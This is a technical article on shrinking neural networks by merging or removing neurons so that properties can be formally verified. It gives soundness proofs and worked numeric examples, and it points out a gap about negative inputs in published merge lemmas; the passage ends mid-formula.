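# Merging and removing neurons to verify neural networks: soundness, lost precision and spurious counterexamples

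## What is being verified, and why a smaller network can stand in for it

Neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, proves or refutes statements about every output a trained network can produce on a given set of inputs. A proof covers the whole set, which is usually infinite, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The computation needed for such proofs grows quickly with network size, so since 2019 several research groups have merged or removed neurons to get a smaller network whose output bounds the original's, and proved the property on the smaller network.

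### The network and the query

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function to the result. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A hidden layer with weight matrix W and bias vector B therefore computes ReLU(W·v + B), where v holds the previous layer's values. The output layer computes a weighted sum without the ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases using a finite set of examples. They are fixed after training, so the network is then an ordinary, though large, mathematical function.

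One small network will supply the worked numbers from here on. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and one output:

- v1 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2)
- v2 = ReLU(4·x1 − x2)
- v3 = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2)
- y = v1 + v2 + v3

The hidden neurons come from an illustration in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019). The outgoing weights are all 1 here to keep the sums short. The property to prove is y ≤ 10, and this network is small enough to show by hand that it holds. Increasing x1 never lowers the value of any of the three neurons, and increasing x2 never raises it, so y is largest at (1, 0), where it equals 1 + 4 + 2 = 7. The margin, the gap between the threshold and the largest output, is 3.

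A verification query consists of a network N, an input region P and a condition describing the outputs that violate the property, here N(x) > c for some threshold c. If no x in P produces such an output, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. If some x in P does, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and that x is a counterexample.

Most real networks have several outputs, and most properties compare them, but a few extra neurons can turn such a comparison into a single output with a single threshold. Suppose the bad outcome is "y2 > y1 or y2 > y3". Elboher and colleagues add t1 = ReLU(y2 − y1) and t2 = ReLU(y2 − y3), and then a new output z = t1 + t2. Neither t1 nor t2 can be negative, so z > 0 exactly when at least one of the two comparisons holds. For an "and", the network can compute the smaller of two numbers a and b as a − ReLU(a − b), which is positive only when both are.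 For an image classifier with ten classes, "some wrong class scores higher than the right one" is an "or" of nine comparisons, so the translation adds nine ReLU neurons and a sum, which is very little compared with the size of the classifier.

### Why the number of neurons matters

A ReLU is either active, when its input is positive and it outputs that input unchanged, or inactive, when its input is negative and it outputs zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes linear and the query becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. But there are 2ⁿ ways to fix the states of n ReLUs, which is 8 for the running example and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs.

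Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who introduced an early dedicated solver in *Reluplex*, argued that the problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case. Their proof had gaps. For example, to show membership in NP, it relied on guessing a counterexample without showing that one of manageable size must exist. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Restricting attention to a single output is therefore convenient but does not make the problem faster to solve. They also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs, which is the best theoretical reason for wanting fewer of them.

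Typical cases are much easier than the worst case. On networks with 300 ReLUs, Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons (trying the active and inactive cases separately), the bounds it had derived determined the states of the rest. Even so, one property took Reluplex 394,517 seconds, or about 110 hours, over the 41 networks on which it finished, and it timed out on four more. The neuron count is therefore only a rough guide to running time, which depends mainly on the ReLUs whose states the solver cannot determine with little computation.

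### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true of the network. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or returns a real counterexample. Reluplex and its successor Marabou, which many of the merging experiments use, rely on sound and complete procedures. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, contrast such constraint solvers with methods based on abstract interpretation, which track sets of possible values instead of exact ones. Those methods scale better but lose precision. They can be sound, but without further search they are incomplete and sometimes can only return "unknown".

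The simplest of them is bound propagation with intervals. It computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. For the upper end of a weighted sum, take the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight; for the lower end, do the reverse. Then apply the ReLU to both ends. For the running example this gives:

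| Neuron | Range before the ReLU | Range after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | [−2, 1] | [0, 1] |
| v2 | [−1, 4] | [0, 4] |
| v3 | [−3, 2] | [0, 2] |

Adding the last column puts y in [0, 7]. Since 7 is below 10, the query is UNSAT, and the proof took a few additions and no case splits. Complete verifiers use the same arithmetic to avoid unnecessary splits, because a neuron doesn't need one if its range before the ReLU lies entirely on one side of zero. Here all three ranges straddle zero, so a solver that ignored the bound on y would still have to consider three ReLUs.

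The upper bound of 7 is exact only because all three neurons peak at the same input. If the output is v2 − v3 instead, intervals give an upper bound of 4 − 0 = 4, but v2 reaches 4 only at (1, 0), where v3 is 2. The true maximum is 10/3, at (1, 2/3). Interval propagation therefore cannot prove, for example, that the output never exceeds 3.5, even though this is true, because it treats v2 and v3 as if each could take its extreme value regardless of the other.

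Zonotopes keep some of the information that intervals lose about how neurons vary together. They describe a layer's possible values as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each ranging over [−1, 1], and capture these dependencies by letting several neurons share a term. This takes more computation than using intervals.

### UNSAT carries over, SAT does not

A smaller network A, called the abstract network, over-approximates N if A(x) ≥ N(x) for every x in P. If a sound verifier shows that A(x) never exceeds c on P, then N(x) cannot exceed c there either. An UNSAT verdict on A therefore also holds for N, without any need to analyse N itself. If the verifier instead finds an input x in P with A(x) > c, N(x) may or may not exceed c.

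In the running example, 4·x1 − x2 is at least as large as x1 − 2·x2 and 2·x1 − 3·x2 everywhere on the unit square. So v2 is never smaller than v1 or v3, and the one-neuron network A(x) = 3·ReLU(4·x1 − x2) over-approximates the original. Its maximum is 12, at (1, 0).

- With the threshold c = 12, the query on A is UNSAT, and y ≤ 12 is proved for the original.
- With c = 10, the query on A is SAT. The verifier might return (1, 0), where A gives 12 and N gives 7. This is a spurious counterexample: it violates the property on A and not on N.
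- With c = 6, the property is false of N, since N(1, 0) = 7. But the verifier might still return (1, 0.5), where A gives 10.5 and N only 4.

A spurious counterexample shows that A is too coarse to settle the question at that input, but leaves open whether the property holds. Tools respond by undoing part of the reduction and running the verification again. This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR).

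The asymmetry is less limiting than it looks, because over-approximation transfers UNSAT, the verdict that is harder to obtain and check. A counterexample found on the smaller network may not transfer, but anyone can check it by running the original network on it once. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) explains that a proof of UNSAT may have to record a search whose size is exponential in the number of neurons.

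The 2025 work also states the requirement more generally, saying that if the query on A is UNSAT, the query on N must be UNSAT too. This covers abstract networks that return a set of outputs for each input x. The set must contain N(x), and the query on A is UNSAT when none of the sets contains a bad output.

The guarantee holds only if A over-approximates N on all of P and the verifier that examines A is sound. The verifier need not be complete, and an incomplete one may be faster on A, but then the whole procedure can also end in "unknown".

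The same logic applies whatever one simplifies. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella applied it to the activation function, enclosing the smooth sigmoid curve in rectangles and refining the enclosure when a counterexample turned out to be spurious. Their method did not reduce the number of neurons, and they handled only networks with a few dozen.

### Why ordinary pruning will not do

Engineers have long made networks smaller by deleting weights or neurons that contribute little, or by training a small network to imitate a large one. They judge the result by its accuracy on test data. Test accuracy is a sensible standard if the aim is a faster network, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the test set, so a property proved for the small network may not hold for the large one.

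In the running example, v1 has the smallest maximum value of the three neurons. Deleting it leaves the network v2 + v3, which agrees exactly with the original on the three quarters of the input square where v1 is zero. A test set that fell entirely in that region would reveal no difference. However, the pruned network never exceeds 6, while the original reaches 7, so a verifier could correctly prove "y ≤ 6" for the pruned network even though it is false for the original.

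An over-approximating network has the opposite character. The one-neuron network above returns 12 where the original returns 7, and nobody would deploy it in the original's place. It needs to err in one direction only, and by less than the margin at the inputs that matter. (A team that prunes a network, verifies the pruned version and deploys that version is on safe ground. It has proved something about the network it uses, and the original no longer matters.)

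### The networks everyone tests on

Most experiments in this field use the same few networks. The best known are the 45 ACAS Xu networks, an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in all, and five outputs. Each output scores one piece of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network gives the advice with the lowest score. The networks were candidates to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB with less than 3 MB of weights. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification methods, which included 1.5 million simulated encounters, cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points. A typical property to verify is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly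 ahead.

The other common type of query, local robustness, is whether any input that differs from a given input x by at most δ in each coordinate gets a different label. For one point on an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex found such an input at δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists at δ = 0.025. Robustness is also the usual property to verify for image classifiers, because no expert has to write the specification. Papers on merging mostly use small classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 inputs) or CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 3,072 inputs).

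These are now modest targets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and that the competition also included an image network with 138 million parameters. Bounds alone are not enough to solve every query. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that uses only incomplete bound propagation (with tighter bounds than plain intervals), proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold.

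The results were different on the competition's benchmark of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. The best tools settled 152 of 180 queries under a short time limit, 127 with counterexamples and only 25 with proofs. A smaller network that over-approximates the original helps mainly with proofs, so on a benchmark like this one it has few queries on which to make up for the time spent building it.

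## Merging neurons so that the output can only rise

The one-neuron network 3·ReLU(4·x1 − x2) over-approximates the running example because v2 is never smaller than v1 or v3. In most networks, no neuron dominates its neighbours like this. Elboher and colleagues found a rule for building a dominating neuron from two others, provided both push the output in the same direction. Later tools have kept this rule. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) reuses the earlier framework's whole merging step, and *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (Yuehao Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule but picks the neurons differently.

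### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

If a network's output is v1 − v2, where v1 and v2 are neuron values, overestimating v1 makes the output too high, as an over-approximation requires, but overestimating v2 makes it too low, which is unsafe. The method therefore starts by labelling each hidden neuron inc if increasing its value can only raise the output, or dec if increasing its value can only lower it. To check the label of a neuron in layer i, one treats layer i as the input to the remaining layers and changes that neuron's value while holding the rest of the layer fixed.

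"Can only raise" here includes leaving the output unchanged. The formal definition in the 2020 paper requires a strict rise, but a later ReLU may be inactive and stay at zero after a small increase in its input. Soundness requires only that the output doesn't fall.

Many neurons are neither inc nor dec, because they feed one neuron that raises the output and another that lowers it. The remedy is to split such a neuron into copies. Each copy keeps all the incoming weights and the bias, so it has the same value as the original, and each outgoing edge goes to exactly one copy. The next layer receives the same sums as before, so the new network computes the same function with more neurons.

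Elboher and colleagues do the splitting in two passes. The first pass looks only at the signs of the outgoing weights: a "pos" copy keeps the positive ones and a "neg" copy keeps the negative ones. The second pass starts at the output, which is inc by definition, and works backwards one layer at a time. Once layer i+1 has its labels, each neuron in layer i splits again according to whether its edges lead to inc or dec neurons. There are four kinds of edge:

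| Outgoing edge | Effect on the output of raising the neuron | Label in the 2020 method | Label in Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive weight, to an inc neuron | rises or stays | pos, inc | inc |
| Negative weight, to a dec neuron | rises or stays | neg, inc | inc |
| Positive weight, to a dec neuron | falls or stays | pos, dec | dec |
| Negative weight, to an inc neuron | falls or stays | neg, dec | dec |

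A neuron with edges of all four kinds becomes four neurons, so the network can grow by a factor of up to 4.

Liu and colleagues skip the first pass and sort the edges only by their effect on the output, which limits the growth to a factor of 2. In one of their examples, a neuron has three outgoing edges, with weight 2 to an inc neuron, weight 4 to a dec neuron and weight −1 to another inc neuron. They split it into an inc copy with the first edge and a dec copy with the other two. The 2020 method would need three copies because the two edges of the dec copy have different signs.

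The additional distinction between pos and neg isn't necessary for soundness. A merge is safe if both neurons push the output in the same direction, and it makes no difference whether they do so by raising inc neurons or by lowering dec ones. Dropping the distinction saves a lot of neurons at the start. The 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network become up to 1,200 with the four-way split and up to 600 with the two-way split. (The last hidden layer doesn't grow at all if the network has a single output, since each of its neurons has only one outgoing edge.)

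The number of labels also determines how far merging can go. Only neurons with the same labels can merge, so a tool that merges everything it can ends up with at most four neurons per hidden layer under the 2020 scheme and at most two under the other, however wide the layers were. A network with six hidden layers would shrink to at most 24 or 12 hidden neurons, respectively, although networks that small will often be too coarse to prove anything useful.

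### The merge rule

Take two neurons j and k in the same hidden layer with the same labels. A new neuron t replaces them. If j and k are inc, its weights are:

- from each neuron p in the previous layer: w(p,t) = max{w(p,j), w(p,k)}
- bias: b(t) = max{b(j), b(k)}
- to each neuron q in the next layer: w(t,q) = w(j,q) + w(k,q)

If j and k are dec, the minimum replaces the maximum in the first two lines, and the third line stays the same. Elboher and colleagues assume that all biases are zero, and Liu and colleagues add the second line to handle biases. It works for the same reason as the first, since a bias is the weight on an extra neuron whose value is always 1.

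Adding the outgoing weights introduces no error by itself when the two neurons always have equal values. If v_j and v_k both equal v, then 2·v_j + 3·v_k is 5·v, so one neuron with outgoing weight 5 can replace both. The appendix to *DeepAbstract* (2020) proves this for networks in general. All the error in the merge therefore comes from taking the maximum or minimum, which gives the two neurons a common value that may differ from both of their original values.

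### Why the output cannot fall

The 2020 paper states that A(x) ≥ N(x) for every x after a single merge, but omits the proof for lack of space. Liu and colleagues state the same result with an informal explanation. A full proof is short. Let j and k be inc neurons, and let u_p ≥ 0 be the value of neuron p in the previous layer.

1. Because u_p ≥ 0, the product max{w(p,j), w(p,k)}·u_p is at least as large as w(p,j)·u_p and as w(p,k)·u_p. Adding these products over all p, and then adding the larger of the two biases, gives t a weighted sum at least as large as that of j and that of k.
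2. ReLU never decreases when its input increases. So v_t ≥ v_j and v_t ≥ v_k.
3. Each neuron q in the next layer receives (w(j,q) + w(k,q))·v_t from t, which equals w(j,q)·v_t + w(k,q)·v_t. This is exactly what q would receive in the original network if someone overwrote both v_j and v_k with v_t.
4. Overwriting v_j with v_t raises an inc neuron or leaves it unchanged, so the output cannot fall. The same is true of overwriting v_k afterwards. Hence A(x) ≥ N(x).

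For dec neurons the minimum makes v_t no larger than v_j or v_k, and lowering a dec neuron cannot lower the output.

This argument covers one merge. It applies to further merges only if the neurons of the new network still have valid labels. After the splitting, an inc neuron has no negative weight to an inc neuron and no positive weight to a dec neuron. The signs are reversed for a dec neuron. A merge replaces pairs of weights by their sum, maximum or minimum. Both weights in a pair have the same sign or are zero, so the new weight meets the same restriction and every label stays valid. A second merge therefore gives a network A′ with A′(x) ≥ A(x) ≥ N(x), and each further merge preserves the bound.

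In the running example, every outgoing weight is 1 and leads directly to the output, so all three hidden neurons are inc and none needs splitting. Merging v1 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2) with v3 = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) gives a neuron with weight max{1, 2} = 2 on x1, weight max{−2, −3} = −2 on x2 and outgoing weight 2. Its weight on x1 comes from v3 and its weight on x2 from v1, so it matches neither neuron. Merging it with v2 raises the weight on x1 to 4 and the weight on x2 to −1, which gives the same one-neuron network as before.

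| Network | Formula | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | v1 + v2 + v3 | 7 |
| After merging v1 and v3 | 2·ReLU(2·x1 − 2·x2) + ReLU(4·x1 − x2) | 8 |
| After merging all three | 3·ReLU(4·x1 − x2) | 12 |

The network with two hidden neurons proves y ≤ 10 and the network with one does not. (Merging v2 with v3 instead would give a maximum of 9, and merging v1 with v2 would give 10.)

Changing the output to v2 − v1 − v3 makes v1 and v3 dec, so merging them takes the minimum of their incoming weights and gives ReLU(x1 − 3·x2) with outgoing weight −2. At (1, 0) the original output is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 and the merged network returns 4 − 2·1 = 2. Over the whole square, the maximum output rises from 10/3 to 11/3. Taking the maximum of the incoming weights instead would give 4 − 2·2 = 0 at (1, 0), which is below the true output.

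### Values from the previous layer must not be negative

Step 1 of the proof fails if some u_p is negative, because the larger weight then gives the smaller product. For example, a network with one input x and two inc neurons, with incoming weights −1 and −4 and outgoing weights of 1, returns ReLU(1) + ReLU(4) = 5 at x = −1. The rule keeps the larger incoming weight, −1, so the merged network is 2·ReLU(−x), which returns 2 at the same input.

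On the region [−1, 0] this merged network never exceeds 2. Even a sound verifier would therefore prove y ≤ 3 for it, and the tool would report the same bound for the original network, which reaches 5. No later step would catch the mistake, because the tool tests counterexamples only when the verifier finds one.

For the second and later hidden layers of a ReLU network, the condition always holds because the previous layer's values are ReLU outputs, which are never negative. But the first hidden layer reads the network's inputs, which can be negative. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, take normalised inputs, some of which are below zero. Pixel values between 0 and 1 meet the condition, but a robustness query that allows a black pixel to vary by 0.02 in both directions includes −0.02 unless the region is clipped at zero.

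The papers say little about this condition. In the 2020 paper, it appears in the caption of an example, which says that the two incoming values are non-negative because they are outputs of ReLU neurons. The lemma omits the condition and claims the inequality for every x. In *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) prove a related lemma about merged neurons, and their proof states that the incoming values are non-negative because they are ReLU outputs. But it doesn't treat the first hidden layer separately. Liu and colleagues state their lemma for each input without the condition, and Yuehao Liu and colleagues write that the merged neuron is at least as large as the originals "for any given input".

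The published verdicts may still be correct, since a program may shift its inputs, or leave the first hidden layer unmerged, without the paper mentioning it. But a tool that implements the rule from the lemmas alone could report false properties as proved.

The repair is easy when the input region has known lower limits. If input p is never below l_p, replace it by x′_p = x_p − l_p, which starts at zero, and correct each bias in the first hidden layer:

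b′(j) = b(j) + Σ_p w(p,j)·l_p

This does not change what the network computes. In the example, x′ = x + 1, and the two neurons become ReLU(−x′ + 1) and ReLU(−4·x′ + 4). Merging them takes the larger weight, −1, and the larger bias, 4, which gives 2·ReLU(−x′ + 4). At the point where the original returns 5, the merged network now returns 8.

One can also measure an input downwards from its upper limit. With z = −x, which runs from 0 to 1 on the same region, the neurons are ReLU(z) and ReLU(4·z), and they merge into 2·ReLU(4·z). The merged network also returns 8 at x = −1, but at x = 0 it returns the correct value, 0, while the network based on x′ returns 6. Both versions are sound, so a tool can use whichever is tighter for each input.

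The condition can also fail, less obviously, at the neurons that reduce several outputs to one, such as t1 = ReLU(y2 − y1) and t2 = ReLU(y2 − y3) with z = t1 + t2. Their inputs y1, y2 and y3 are weighted sums without a ReLU, so they may be negative. Suppose y1 = −3, y2 = −1 and y3 = 0. Then y2 > y1, so the bad outcome has occurred, and z = 2 + 0 = 2. Merging t1 and t2 by the maximum rule leaves a weight of 1 on y2 and zero on the other two, so the merged network returns 2·ReLU(−1) = 0 and the violation disappears. A tool can avoid this by leaving t1 and t2 unmerged, which adds very little work, or by substituting the formulas for y1, y2 and y3 into t1 and t2, so that their inputs come directly from the last ReLU layer.

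### What this means for tanh and other activation functions

The proof uses only the facts that ReLU's output never decreases when its input increases and is never negative. Liu and colleagues tested only ReLU networks, but they write that their method could handle any monotonic activation function, and name sigmoid and tanh. The merging rule does work for sigmoid, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, again provided that the inputs are non-negative. As it stands, the rule does not work for tanh, because tanh's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and every hidden layer can therefore pass negative values to the next.

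The earlier counterexample carries over with small changes. A tanh neuron with value tanh(−1) ≈ −0.76 feeds two inc neurons, also with tanh, through weights −1 and −4. Their values are about 0.64 and 1.00, which add up to 1.64. Merging them with the larger weight, −1, gives 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, which is too low.

Shifting the activation function also works here. In *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) proved a general version of this repair for a different kind of merging, in which each weight of the smaller network is a set of possible values, and so is its output. If an activation function σ never goes below some constant C on the input region, they replace it in the hidden layers with max(σ + |C|, 0) and subtract the effect of the shift in the next layer. The new network has the same outputs on that region, all its hidden values are non-negative, and it needs at most one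 extra neuron per layer to carry the constants. For tanh, C is −1. The constant doesn't have to be tight, so a quickly computed bound is enough for other functions.

In the tanh example, the shift turns −0.76 into 0.24 and gives the two neurons biases of 1 and 4. The merged neuron then has weight −1 and bias 4, and twice its value is about 2.00, which is above 1.64.

Sotoudeh and Thakur needed the shift for a somewhat different reason, because their requirement applies to the outputs of the merged neurons. Their example uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant (here 0.5) instead of setting them to zero. Two neurons with values 1 and −0.5 feed three outputs, which are their sum and each neuron alone, so the outputs are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. After the merge, a single value feeds all three outputs through non-negative weights, so the outputs can no longer have opposite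 signs and the resulting set doesn't contain the true answer. They prove that for any activation function that takes both positive and negative values, the same failure occurs in some network.

The maximum rule only has to bound one output from above, so the merged neurons can safely take negative values at that step. Those values cause problems if the tool also merges neurons in the next layer that take them as input. In a deep network with the same activation function throughout, the two requirements mostly coincide. They differ at the network's inputs, which Sotoudeh and Thakur's method never merges, so these can be negative without causing problems.

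The two methods also give different results for functions with jumps. For example, suppose a threshold function returns its input if this is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Two neurons with this function and weights 1 and −1 on an input of 1 have the values 1 and 0, which sum to 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method needs a single value equal to their average, 0.5, which this function never returns. Their merged network can return only 0 or 2, not the original 1, so it is unsound. The maximum rule gives 2, which is a valid upper bound. This rule requires that the function never decreases, but the function need not be continuous.

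### The order of merges across layers

When a tool merges neurons within one layer, the order of merges doesn't affect the final weights, because the maximum and the sum of several weights are the same in any order. Liu and colleagues show with a small example that the order can change the weights when a tool merges neurons in two adjacent layers. The 2020 paper's claim that the order "does not matter" and that only the final grouping of the neurons determines the weights is therefore correct within one layer but not across adjacent layers.

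To see why, take neurons r1 and r2 in one hidden layer and s1 and s2 in the next. All four are inc, all biases are zero, and the weights between them are:

| | to s1 | to s2 |
|---|---|---|
| from r1 | 1 | 3 |
| from r2 | 4 | 2 |

The tool merges r1 with r2 and s1 with s2, which leaves one edge between the two new neurons. If it merges the later layer first, it takes the larger weight in each row (3 and 4), then adds them when it merges r1 and r2, so the edge has weight 7. If it merges the earlier layer first, it adds the weights in each column (5 and 5), then takes the maximum when it merges s1 and s2, so the edge has weight 5.

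Both networks are sound, since each merge is sound by itself, but they can lead to different verdicts. Suppose r1 and r2 both equal x, with x between 0 and 1, and the output is s1 + s2. The original output is 10·x. Merging the earlier layer first gives 2·5·x = 10·x, with no error, while merging the later layer first gives 2·7·x = 14·x. Only the first network is enough to prove that the original output never exceeds 12.

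For a given grouping, merging the earlier layer first is never worse than merging the later layer first. Merging the earlier layer first gives a weight equal to the largest column sum. Merging the later layer first gives the sum of the largest entries in each row, which is at least as large because those entries can come from different columns. With dec neurons in the later layer, minima replace maxima and the inequality reverses, which again favours starting with the earlier layer. Since hidden values are non-negative, the tighter weights give a tighter output for every input.

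This is slightly at odds with the approach of Yuehao Liu and colleagues, who favour merging in deeper layers first. They argue that errors grow as they pass from layer to layer, and that working from the back saves recomputing the neurons' ranges. These may well be good reasons for choosing which neurons to merge. But a tool could choose its groups from the back and then compute the weights from the front, which would give an abstract network of the same size that is at least as tight. However, the order also restricts which merges a tool can undo first during refinement.

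Any grouping of neurons with the same labels still leads to an over-approximation, as the 2020 paper's corollary states. But the same grouping can produce different networks depending on the order in which neurons are merged, so an implementation has to fix that order too.

### One classification per output

The labels start from the output and work backwards, so they belong to the property as much as to the network. In the running example, suppose that the question is how low y can go instead of how high. The output to bound from above is then −y, and v1, v2 and v3 all change from inc to dec. Merging them now takes the minimum of each weight and gives −3·ReLU(x1 − 3·x2). Together with the earlier merge this encloses y from both sides:

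3·ReLU(x1 − 3·x2) ≤ y ≤ 3·ReLU(4·x1 − x2)

At (1, 0) the bounds are 3 and 12, and the true value is 7. Neither network can replace the other.

Comparisons between outputs have the same effect. For the property "y2 > y1 or y2 > y3", y2 is inc and the other two are dec. For "y1 > y2 or y1 > y3", y1 and y2 swap labels. This can change how the edges are sorted in every earlier layer, and therefore which neurons may merge. In their robustness tests on ACAS Xu, Elboher and colleagues compared the network's chosen advisory at a given point with the runner-up. Five advisories give 20 such ordered pairs, each with its own labels.

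Changing only the threshold c or the input region P is easier. The labels and the merge rule depend on neither, so the same abstract network over-approximates the original for any threshold and on any region where the inputs are non-negative. If the tool has shifted the inputs, the network remains valid on any region that satisfies the limits used for the shift. It may still be a poor choice for the new query, because a merge that loses little precision in one region can lose a lot in another.

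## Removing neurons by replacing them with constants or ranges

The merge rule doesn't use the input region P, but many neurons hardly vary when P is small. If the values a neuron can take for inputs in P are known, a tool can replace the neuron with a constant or a range.

### Neurons that are zero or linear everywhere on P

If P is the part of the unit square where x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5, the weighted sums in v1 and v3 never exceed −0.5, so both neurons are inactive throughout P and y equals v2. If P is instead the part where x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.25, all three sums are non-negative, so no ReLU changes its input and y = 7·x1 − 6·x2. Researchers call a neuron stable if its ReLU stays in one state throughout P, and unstable otherwise.

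Removing stable neurons does not change the network's output on P, so both SAT and UNSAT verdicts carry over to the original network. Outside P, the reduced network can be wrong in the unsafe direction. At (1, 0), v2 alone gives 4, while the original gives 7. At (0, 1), the linear formula gives −6, while the original gives 0.

To remove an inactive neuron, a tool deletes it and all its edges. Removing an active neuron requires a substitution, which *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) describes. If v = b_v + Σ c_i·x_i, and the next layer contains u = b_u + c·v + …, then u becomes (b_u + c·b_v) + Σ c·c_i·x_i + …, and v is no longer needed. The new edges skip a layer, which some verifiers do not support.

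Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, keep the network in ordinary layered form. When k active neurons feed a layer of n neurons, their method replaces the k neurons with n new ones, each carrying the combined linear contribution to one neuron in that layer. If a new neuron could go negative on P, the method adds a constant to it so that its ReLU has no effect, then subtracts the constant in the next layer.

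In the paper's example, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed five ReLU neurons, which feed two outputs. One of the five is always inactive, three are always active and one, u, is unstable. Substitution gives y1 = x1 − x2 + 1 − u and y2 = 3·x1 + x2 + 7 + u. The linear part of y2 never falls below 3, so it can pass through a ReLU unchanged. The linear part of y1 can fall to −1, so its neuron computes x1 − x2 + 2 and the output subtracts 1. Three hidden neurons replace the original five. The exchange saves neurons only if k is larger than n, so the method starts next to the output layer, which is usually small, and works backwards.

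### Finding the stable neurons

Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, looked for neurons in the 45 ACAS Xu networks that are zero for every input. They first ran each network on 20,000 random inputs and ruled out every neuron that was ever non-zero. Sampling cannot prove that a neuron is always zero, so they then gave Marabou a separate query for each of the 1,069 remaining neurons. Each query included only the layers up to that neuron. Marabou proved that 535 of them, or 4% of all hidden neurons, are always zero and can be removed. It showed that 15 can be non-zero and reached its four-hour limit on the other 519.

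These proofs have a small gap. Marabou could not express the condition v ≠ 0, so Gokulanathan and colleagues checked whether v could reach 0.01. Even if it cannot, v may still take values between 0 and 0.01. They found that the choice of tolerance made very little difference, because neurons tended either to be useless or to take large values, but this observation is not a guarantee. Checking whether the weighted sum before the ReLU can be zero or more would close the gap, because if it cannot, the neuron is always inactive.

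Sampling alone is a much weaker basis for removing a neuron. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that finds neurons inactive on, for example, 99% of sampled inputs, shifts their biases to switch them off completely, and deletes them. As with ordinary pruning, a property proved for the reduced network may not hold for the original.

Running one query per neuron takes a lot of computation, and Zhong and colleagues prove that deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. According to *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025), finding every inactive neuron is almost equivalent to solving the original problem. In practice, tools therefore rely on bound propagation, which misses some stable neurons, but those stay in the network. Zhong and colleagues used CROWN, a fast bound propagation method,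 to reduce a classifier with 1,536 hidden neurons to an average of 992 in 0.14 seconds. A tighter variant, α-CROWN, reduced the average to 901 but took 3.1 seconds.

The bounds must hold for every input in P. While working on one case of a split, a solver also derives tighter bounds, which it can use within that case but not outside it. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that a solver can replace a ReLU with its linear piece, without error, whenever the current constraints imply the ReLU's state. Its method attaches a certificate to each such replacement.

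The number of stable neurons depends heavily on the size of P. Over the whole input domain of the ACAS Xu networks, Lahav and Katz could remove only 4.2% of the neurons without error. They then cut the domain into 32,768 equal boxes and treated each as its own region. Bounds from an optimisation solver showed that 67.3% of the neurons were stable in an average box. On a random sample of 50 boxes, adding verification queries brought the figure to 70.2%. About a fifth of these stable neurons were always active, so a search for zeros alone would have missed them. In some boxes they could remove every neuron, though some of these removals preserved only the network's choice of label.

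### Why large reductions can bring small speed-ups

Zhong and colleagues tested 12 image classifiers on 359 robustness queries, after setting aside those with known counterexamples. Their reduced networks were 10.6 times smaller on average. Reducing the largest classifier from 286,820 ReLU neurons to about 7,200 took 3.5 seconds. But α,β-CROWN, the complete verifier that won the 2021 and 2022 verification competitions, ran only 1.52 times as fast on average on the reduced networks as on the originals, and proved 11 more properties.

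A likely reason is that the worst-case search grows exponentially only with the number U of unstable neurons, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains. Removing stable neurons reduces the computation for each subproblem but doesn't change U. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier, gained more. Its bound propagation time grows with the cube of the layer width, and on the reduced networks it ran about twice as fast and proved 60.6% more images robust.

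(The equivalence between the original and reduced networks holds in exact arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation uses floating-point numbers and therefore introduces rounding errors.)

To lower U, a tool has to remove unstable neurons and accept some error. Lahav and Katz replace such a neuron with a straight line. If its weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the line

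u/(u − l)·z − l·u/(2·(u − l))

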